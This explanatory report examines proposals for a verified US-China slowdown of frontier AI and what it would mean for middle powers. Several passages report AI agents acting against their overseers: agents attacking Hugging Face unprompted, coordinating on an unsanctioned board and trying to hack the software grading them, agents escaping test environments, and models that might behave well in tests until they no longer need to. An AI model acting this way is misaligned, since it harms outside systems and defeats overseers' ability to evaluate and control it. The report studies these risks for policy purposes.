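# A Verified US-China AI Slowdown and Its Consequences for Middle Powers

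## What a verified slowdown is and which countries count as middle powers

A verified slowdown of artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement between states to slow the improvement of the most capable AI systems, in which each party can check that the others comply without having to trust them. Most discussion concerns an agreement between the United States and China, because companies in those two countries build almost all of these systems. As of early December 2026, no such agreement exists. The two governments have a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither has committed to slowing down.

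An agreement would affect other countries, and they could help or hinder it. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwanese factories make most of those chips, and many states host data centres or buy AI services. The middle powers are the countries in this position that have some influence of their own.

### Frontier AI and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. A company trains such a system by feeding text, images and worked tasks into a very large mathematical model and adjusting the model's billions of internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its outputs improve. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is a separate activity. Training and running a model both use compute, which means chips, data centres and electricity.

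Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs and abilities of AI systems, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Its much more speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, is 5 × 10^26, about 24 times as much. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, which falls between those two estimates.

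Governments can count chips more easily than any other ingredient of frontier AI. An AI chip is a physical object that costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), and very few factories can make one. Algorithms and datasets are harder to track because anyone can copy them in minutes and carry them over a border unseen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s (a 2022 Nvidia chip used as the common yardstick) and notes that one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in AI data centres. Taiwan also does nearly all the packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, so governments can learn a good deal about where chips go from customs records. Company accounts are another source, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes estimates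 that start from earnings reports and corporate disclosures. A government with the power to demand records could make better estimates than an outside institute.

The count is still incomplete. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres, which US rules generally allow. A national total is also a better guide to what a country could train than to what it is training, because most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers.

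### Slowdown, pause, ban and pacing

In a slowdown, AI capability keeps rising but less quickly, whereas a pause holds it at a fixed level for a period. The most common proposal, a ceiling on the compute that a developer may use for one training run, does not produce a pause. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under the ceiling, even one below what developers commonly use today. According to Epoch's data, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, yet the March 2025 version scores well above the original GPT-4 on Epoch's general index of capability.

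A permanent ban would forbid systems above some level of ability. A few authors want this, but most proposed limits would eventually end, because they also hold back whatever good the technology would do. Finke recommends a fixed term, after which an organisation founded at the start would set the conditions for further development.

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for "pacing", their word for matching the speed of development to the state of safeguards. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, observe that the industry has not settled whether this refers to capability thresholds, the use of compute, or the split between running current models and developing new ones. Companies that pace voluntarily can stop at any time, and Beijing has no means of checking whether they are pacing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues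 that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). On that reasoning, a longer slowdown needs China's participation.

People want more time for several reasons. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and some researchers think this is the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has recently doubled about every month. Developers may also lose control of what they build. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, in ten test runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Malicious users could get help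 with biological weapons or cyberattacks. AI could also cause disruption without malice or malfunction, above all by eliminating jobs faster than societies can adjust. These worries call for different remedies, and a government worried mainly about unemployment may want a different agreement from one that fears extinction.

### The distribution of compute and capability

The two prospective parties have very unequal AI compute. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves around 18% for the rest of the world. The American share is rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese press report on the same data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China's share is higher by number of chips, at 18%, but many of those chips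 are weaker models. Domestic production will not close the gap soon. Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The Chinese figures are less certain than the American ones. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used an earlier Epoch dataset, treat them as lower bounds because there is so little public information about China's computing infrastructure. But even if China had twice the compute that Epoch estimates, it would still have less than a third of the American amount.

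The two countries are much closer in capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a possible lag of up to nine months and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one.

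The gap looks tiny on other measures. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 3% on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's index, reports that the best American model was 39 points ahead in March in a ranking based on users' votes. On the usual scale for such rankings, users would prefer it in about 56 of 100 comparisons. These findings do not contradict the lag in months, because leading models can score close together on a test that all of them nearly pass, even if one got there half a year earlier. The lag in months matters more for a slowdown because it indicates how long the follower would need to catch up if the leader stood still.

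Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run them. Epoch AI finds that the best of these models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, though the lag in cyber capabilities is six to seven months. The strongest open-weight models in Epoch's data are Chinese, which implies that China's lag on this index in early 2026 was closer to four months than to the long-run figure of seven. CAISI's estimate from the same spring is eight months, so it seems safest to put the lag somewhere between four and nine months. For countries other than the US and China, the open-weight lag is roughly how long they wait for a free copy of a model near the frontier.

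### Which countries count as middle powers

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition of a middle power. Schwab and colleagues list the usual criteria (military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies, and a state's own description of itself) and note that writers on AI use the term more narrowly. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) uses it for advanced economies that have some specialty or source of leverage in a world dominated by two AI powers, and offers the G20 without the United States and China as a shorthand. Schwab and colleagues prefer to count jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but can influence how companies deploy models through their market, regional influence or regulation. Kenya and Nigeria qualify under this definition because both are drafting demanding rules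 for AI providers.

Each definition fits some countries poorly. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, which both train their own general models, and the two countries count as middle powers only because those models' estimated training compute is below 10^26 operations. Some of Epoch's tables list Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. The G20 shorthand omits Taiwan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and includes the Netherlands only through the European Union, although an agreement on chips could hardly work without some of these countries.

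A broader definition is more useful for judging a US-China slowdown. Under it, a middle power is any advanced or large economy that trails the US and China in frontier AI but has some influence in AI's supply chain, market or diplomacy. These countries' sources of influence differ a great deal.

- The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan hold parts of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, needed for the finest circuits, and does not ship them to China, as Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, notes. Japan supplies other tools and materials. South Korea is the main source of high-bandwidth memory, which together with packaging was the bottleneck in AI chip production in 2025. Taiwan makes and packages the chips themselves. Its status is special: Beijing claims the island, and most governments, including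 Washington, do not recognise it as a state, so it could hardly sign a treaty in its own name.
- The Gulf states, chiefly the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, offer energy, capital and sites for data centres. Hosting gives less control than it seems to. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many customers connect from abroad.
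- The European Union and India are large markets. The EU is also the only one of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied to impose a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Researchers dispute how far its rules reach beyond Europe, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork.
- The United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore have research and diplomacy. Britain's AI Security Institute has enough technical standing that it and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026. Canada has long been a centre of AI research, and Singapore keeps working relations with both Washington and Beijing.

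The groups overlap (Japan is both a large market and a supplier), and their influence differs. A country that can withhold a machine has a kind of veto, while one with respected scientists has to persuade. None of them has much compute of its own compared with the leaders. Even Britain, Germany and Japan, once major supercomputing nations, had only marginal roles in AI supercomputers by 2025.

### What a scenario can show

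No slowdown has happened yet, so analysts study how one would affect these countries by stating a set of assumptions and working out what would follow. Finke supposes, for instance, that the NATO states and China sign, that the limit applies to training compute, that the American lead stays near seven months, and that no party can remotely switch off another's chips. Some of these assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, so an arrangement that works under them should also work in better conditions. AI Frontiers compares three scenarios, in which the great powers keep their models to themselves, sell them widely, or follow opposite policies. A place in the chip supply chain helps a middle power in both of the first two, which makes that finding more trustworthy than one that depends on a single scenario.

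A scenario cannot show how likely its own events are. Vivid detail makes a scenario more convincing but less probable, because each added step might not happen. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. A scenario may also leave out the event that would matter most.

Some scenarios are recommendations and others are forecasts, and readers often confuse the two. Plan A, the slowdown in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), is a recommendation, which can be sound even if nobody follows it. Someone can give a US-China agreement a 5% chance and still think it the best course available, or expect an agreement and think it a mistake. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the companies' calls for pacing as fearmongering. That makes an early agreement less likely, but it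 weakens the case for seeking one only to the extent that a failed attempt would do harm.

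## Choosing what to limit and for how long

A slowdown agreement could limit the compute used in a training run, the supply of chips, the abilities of finished models, or the research that makes training more efficient. Three detailed proposals make different choices. Plan A would let abilities rise slowly to an agreed ceiling and then hold them there. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, would stop almost all large training until people know how to make superintelligence safe. In his essays on pacing, Dario Amodei asks developers to keep advancing, but only as fast as their safeguards allow.

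### Plan A

Six authors wrote Plan A for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as a long year-by-year story with more than a dozen supplements. Two shorter accounts are Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the text, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026), an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors. According to the announcement of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the deal delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

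In the story, AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election, and the new administration reaches a deal with Beijing in 2029. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can inspect. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and at the same rate. The ceiling reaches the level of the best human experts by about 2035 and stays there. The two countries spend the next five years on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Around 2040, once they are confident they have solved it, they give AI systems the final say over a few dangerous levers such as nuclear weapons, and development restarts. The date is not fixed, and Rodriguez and Cox note that the pause can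 continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek can legally continue training models and selling access to them, and people in every country can use the models. Conversations between customers and models stay private, but companies have to publish how they train their systems and what happens on their research clusters. Kokotajlo argues that outsiders could then spot unsafe practices and see which values a company puts into its models. Weaker companies and countries could also catch up, he argues, which would prevent a few executives from controlling all the expert-level AI in the world.

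Under the plan, compute keeps growing while the parties try to hold back improvements in algorithms. Chips are easier to count than algorithms, and soldiers can destroy them if the deal fails. A better algorithm helps a hidden project as much as a legal one, and it stays known even if the deal fails. Astral Codex Ten warns that once university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, a deal between distrustful parties can no longer work, because anyone could hide a few machines. The plan also needs more compute to run a huge number of expert-level systems that work on alignment.

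If compute keeps growing under the deal and the deal collapses after some years, Kokotajlo says, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. He therefore wants the parties to destroy the data centres built after the deal if it breaks down. This makes the expansion worth the risk only if each government believes that the other side's new data centres would be destroyed.

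Life would still change quickly under this slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox report that the economy in the scenario is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. Governments then cap growth at one doubling a year because unequal growth could restart the rivalry. They enforce the cap through a cap-and-trade system for compute, in which a country needs permits to use more of it. In Astral Codex Ten's example, if the US economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American one would gain a ninefold advantage within ten years. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and most people live on a citizen's dividend. The dividend starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for a steep fall in prices. This 64-fold rise is far more than annual doubling of the economy could supply, and it happens because the scenario ties the payment to the output of compute.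 Kokotajlo expects material comfort along with social upheaval that would be "bewildering and scary".

These numbers are the least certain in the plan. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects objections to it, thinks its estimate of how fast AI would spread through the economy is optimistic, but that a slower spread would leave its recommendation largely unchanged. That seems right for the limits on training, although a government that expected ordinary growth would have far less money to compensate people who lose out.

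### The MIRI draft agreement

Where Plan A relies on a ceiling that moves, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose fixed numbers. The United States and China would lead a coalition, open to all states, that applies these rules to training:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval in advance and may use only techniques on an approved list.
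- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking.
- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

The upper limit is low. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about 21 times the permitted amount of compute, and training Grok 4 took 500 times. Even the cheaply trained DeepSeek V3 took about three times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose this level because they expect models below it to be harmless with current algorithms, and because it leaves some room for algorithms to improve. They describe all their numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

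A second set of rules covers hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that could legally go undeclared, need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so their owner could evade the approval rule fairly easily. Reaching 10^24 would take them nearly two years, so the owner would struggle to break the ban.

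Unlike most proposals, the draft also restricts research. It would outlaw work that advances towards superintelligence and work that would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they defend it by pointing out that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year, and sometimes much faster. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Methods quite unlike today's might need far less compute still. The ban would directly affect only the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills for such work. Self-driving cars, medical technology and other specialised uses could receive exemptions, some of them for training runs above the general limit.

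Existing models would stay in use. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them, so a recall would be hopeless. The cap on further training is meant to stop people from making these models much stronger. Leaving them in use assumes that they are safe to run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if someone had trained a system capable of catastrophic harm, an agreement would also have to control how models are run, by more invasive means. Every stronger model that companies have released since they wrote in 2025 makes the assumption harder to defend, and a government would have to examine it before adopting the draft now.

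### Amodei's proposal to pace development

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has made progress much faster since the summer of 2026. Second, in the same summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being asked to. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

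Under his proposal, outside evaluators would confirm that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models. There would be a series of checkpoints, at which a developer would hold a model back if something looked wrong. The proposal includes no FLOP limit and no halt to training. He sets out three steps, which need not happen in order.

In the first step, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. The evaluators check safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Anthropic has committed to this and has since begun working with such a team. Next, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek to coordinate with authoritarian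 ones as far as verification permits. Throughout, the United States would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and would act against model theft and unauthorised distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". The speed limits most resemble the caps in the other two proposals. They are meant to stop AI systems from building their successors with little human involvement, which Plan A also tries to prevent.

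Critics question both the proposal's author and its reasoning. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but observes that Anthropic is currently winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. Embedded evaluators partly address this concern because they are outsiders, but for now their presence is also voluntary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the underlying belief that competent management and moderate caution can make the risks very small, which he thinks Amodei asserts more than he argues. A year or two of extra time would be enough for someone who shares that belief, but anyone who rejects it will find pacing far too weak.

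| | Plan A | MIRI draft | Amodei's pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No fixed limit; large runs only in monitored data centres | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed above 10^22 | No fixed limit |
| Chip supply | Keeps growing under joint US-Chinese control | Production continues under tracking; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents go to declared sites | No general limit; US export controls on China stay |
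| Capability level | Ceiling rises to top human experts by about 2035, then holds | No direct limit | Checkpoints, which outside evaluators confirm |
| Research | Companies publish it; governments slow gains in algorithms | Ban on work towards superintelligence or against verification | Speed limits on AI that improves itself |
| Duration | About ten years, longer if alignment remains unsolved | As long as the danger lasts, potentially decades | No end date; an extra year or two would already help |
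| Existing models | Stay in use | Stay in use; further training limited to 10^23 FLOP | Stay in use |

### How well each limit works

Two hostile governments can agree on what a cap on training compute means, because they can count chips, multiply by hours and compare the result with the limit. But as training becomes more efficient, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. If efficiency goes on improving threefold a year, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today will need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and would then fall below the level at which the MIRI draft requires any approval. Negotiators could lower the thresholds to keep up, but they would also have to lower the limit on undeclared clusters, from 16 H100-equivalents to fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Enforcing that limit could soon require monitoring home computers, which Scher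 and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. Their ban on research is meant to prevent the efficiency gains that cause this problem.

Training caps also don't limit improvements that come from running a model for longer. Since OpenAI's o-series, developers have got better answers by having models reason at length before replying. Scher and colleagues list this among the signs that the link between training compute and danger may be weakening.

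A cap on capability avoids these problems because it directly limits what governments fear, such as a system that can design a pathogen or disable a power grid. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but they use the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. Under a capability cap, the parties may therefore learn of a breach only once the forbidden system exists.

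The parties would also have to trust their tests. During the Hugging Face incident, according to Amodei, the agents tried to hack into the software that was grading their performance. Kokotajlo raises a related worry that a misaligned system that understands its own situation might behave well until it no longer had to. A misaligned model below the ceiling would then appear safe in tests, and the parties would raise the ceiling. Plan A offers some protection, since open research lets rivals check how a company trained its model, and other companies' AI systems monitor what it does. The parties would still rely heavily on evaluation, and a ceiling defined as "top human expert" is vague because models improve unevenly. A model could be better than every human programmer but mediocre at chemistry.

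Some critics think the ceiling in Plan A is too high. In a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one reader argues that nobody could run millions of expert-level systems for years without losing control of them or producing superintelligence by accident. A defender of the plan's modelling replies that AI research on legal chips would be transparent and tightly regulated, while a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal. This reply addresses cheating more than the risk of losing control of the permitted systems. To keep control of those systems, the plan depends on guarded data centres that an expert-level AI could not escape. Astral Codex Ten accepts that none of these defences would hold a true superintelligence.

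Governments could instead limit the number of chips. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant proposes a variant called Plan A*, which lets algorithms improve but slows everything down by heavily restricting chip production. The participant thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. A chip limit is about as easy to count as a training limit and harder to get around, since it constrains training, research experiments and running a model for a long time to answer a question. Another participant claims, without giving a derivation, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, a chip limit would slow algorithms too. Much of the burden would fall on ordinary users, because the same chips serve customers. Kokotajlo has suggested a milder rule that avoids this by requiring a company to devote, say, 80% of its compute to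 customers and allowing it to use only 20% for research and development.

### The objection from efficient algorithms

All limits on data centres assume that powerful AI needs data centres. Another commenter under the announcement, citing the researcher Steven Byrnes, thinks unrestricted research will probably produce an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. On this view, an agreement should control ideas, as Washington has long done with radar and nuclear weapons. Researchers would need a security clearance, passing on advanced knowledge would be a serious crime, and Chinese and American officials would be constantly present in each other's laboratories. Plan A would instead make companies publish their methods. The commenter points out that AI has grown through this kind of openness, as when Google published the transformer design on which OpenAI and Anthropic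 built their success.

The AI Futures Project's side answers that Plan A does include measures to slow research on algorithms, though it does not forbid researchers to talk to one another. It also argues that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge a company's safety claims. Another participant adds that secrecy shared by two governments would be a poor basis for a deal. If Washington and Beijing both knew a very efficient algorithm, each could run it secretly, and the agreement would survive only if both were too afraid of the result to try.

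Such a discovery may also be unlikely. Plan A's defender under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that radical new designs that work far below frontier levels of compute have been rare, and that people have long tried to imitate the brain without success. Sudden jumps also seem unlikely based on Scher and colleagues' numbers. To shrink a training run from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to the 10^22 that the MIRI draft leaves unsupervised, researchers would need a 50,000-fold efficiency gain, or between five and six advances as large as the transformer. But ordinary progress, at threefold a year, would produce the same gain in about ten years. Controls on research are therefore probably unnecessary for a deal of two or three years but necessary for one that has to last for decades. That need is a serious difficulty for Plan A* and for any other long agreement that lets algorithms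 improve.

### Ten years or several decades

The proposed slowdowns differ in length mainly because their proponents disagree about how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues think five years might help a lot but still not be enough. Kokotajlo believes a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers alone, but that a billion trustworthy expert-level AI systems, running at a hundred times the speed of human thought, might finish the work in a few years. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments carried out Plan A.

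Plan A therefore keeps scaling for a while to get these assistants. Scher and colleagues regard this as a gamble. Early expert-level systems might be unable to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The method also requires systems that are already aligned or safely under control, and it is hard to be confident of either. Halting at today's level would avoid this gamble, but researchers would have to work without the assistants' help.

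The scenario also sketches a longer alternative, Plan S (for "shutdown"). Its supporters hope to gain more than 25 years, and the AI Futures Project calls it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". The AI Futures Project prefers the shorter plan chiefly because it does not expect an agreement to last. Astral Codex Ten cites the START treaties on nuclear arsenals, which held for a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Hidden projects would also catch up over time, particularly under a shutdown, when the projects they are chasing would stand still. Plan A has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Its defender in the discussion of Mowshowitz's post puts the chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade before 2040 at around 50%.

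People also disagree about how to use the extra decades. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion would use them to raise human intelligence biologically, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. One objection is that a large increase across the whole population is very unlikely even within 60 years, while a small number of enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. Without some such purpose, a longer halt mostly postpones the problem, although delay is still valuable to anyone who expects the alternative to be fatal.

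### The case against any pause

Many people reject all of these plans because they doubt the forecast behind them. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If that is several decades too early, an agreement would impose heavy burdens to prevent something that was not about to happen. Mowshowitz says that anyone who does not expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A, and Astral Codex Ten concedes that the argument fails if AI will produce no more than a few useful inventions in the 2040s.

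Opponents can also object to the timing of a pause. Amodei thinks the pause campaigners demanded in 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about the dangers of later ones. He says they can learn a lot from current models. A sceptic could reply that by 2029 a pause in 2026 may seem just as premature. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting, because no one can tell in advance which training run will cross a dangerous threshold, and an agreement reached after that would need much harsher controls.

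Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Astral Codex Ten adds that AI might help prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which remain possible while the world waits. The amount of harm depends on the proposal. Plan A predicts cures for various diseases during its slowdown, because expert-level systems would be at work from the mid-2030s. Under the MIRI draft, medicine would have to rely on existing general models and specialised tools, possibly for decades.

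In his second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues partly that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but this argument is much weaker against an agreement that also binds China. Other critics worry about the domestic effects of enforcement. Scher and colleagues admit that a state could abuse the power to gather all large computers in registered buildings and track researchers. They answer that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

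Finally, a pause could make the eventual race more dangerous, because chips would pile up while the limits held and developers could use all of them at once when the limits failed. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this the "dry tinder" problem. The danger depends largely on which limit the parties choose. Few chips would pile up under an agreement that restricts chip production. If the agreement restricts only training runs, companies can keep buying chips to serve their customers, and most of those chips can also train models.

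## What would bring Washington and Beijing to an agreement

None of these limits can last without the consent of both governments. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI was on the agenda each time.

### The diplomatic record of 2026

US and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Xi and President Biden affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, this was mainly because generalists ran it and no institution with both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over those models backed them.

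Trump and Xi returned to the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the meeting, but Washington at first issued no statement of its own.

Alarm grew in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, between the 11th and the 13th. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring software operated. Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, writes in The Indian Express' *US and China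 are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* that agents from Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta have also escaped their test environments and reached outside systems. He blames the environments' poor design.

When Amodei and other company heads then called for pacing, Reuters asked China's foreign ministry to respond. Its spokesman said on 14 September that spreading threat narratives and engaging in "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that he read this as an answer to Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States, and that Beijing took no position on any particular way of slowing down. On the same day, China released a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance for developers rather than law. Although Beijing had rejected the companies'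 proposal, the framework officially recognises much of the danger behind it. The risks it names include AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments.

The AI dialogue first met shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it was part of the eighth round of trade talks, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads for the American side. At the summit, the two governments confirmed the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their official accounts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council uses "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue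 amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. According to The Brussels Times, Trump wrote at the time that he wanted AI "exactly where it is".

Bessent described the American aims most fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, but said the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

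Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The next day, Bessent said on television that the two leaders had agreed on one substantive point, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. The same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had opposed regulation. Trump did not explain what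 the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

Neither government has accepted a limit on training compute, chips, research or model abilities. They have not agreed to inspect each other's data centres, and the guardrails have no published text. The next official meeting after Shenzhen, on 23–24 November, was about farm trade, as Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports. Bessent's aides and their Chinese counterparts may have another chance to discuss AI in December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

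### Why neither government slows down alone

Reddy describes the AI race as a collective action problem at two levels. A company that delays a product or spends heavily on safety may lose customers to one that does not, and a government that restrains its companies may lose ground to a rival government. Washington could solve the first problem with a law that binds every American company, but no higher authority can bind the two governments in the same way.

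The table below ranks the four possible outcomes for each government, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | China slows down | China keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| The US slows down | Both gain time to make AI safe. US 3, China 3 | China catches up and may overtake. US 1, China 4 |
| The US keeps racing | The US extends its lead. US 4, China 1 | The danger grows and neither gains much on the other. US 2, China 2 |

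If outcomes are ranked from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), Washington does better by racing whether China slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). Beijing faces the same choice, so both race and each gets its second-worst outcome, although both would do better if both slowed down. Promises to slow down do not solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each government would still gain by secretly breaking its promise.

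How each government ranks the possible outcomes depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. If officials in both capitals came to believe that the winner would probably lose control of the AI it had built, they would prefer a joint slowdown to a lead of their own. Each government would then slow down as long as it expected the other to do so. Neither would want to cheat, but each would still need reassurance about the other. A government that feared the race even more might slow down whatever its rival did.

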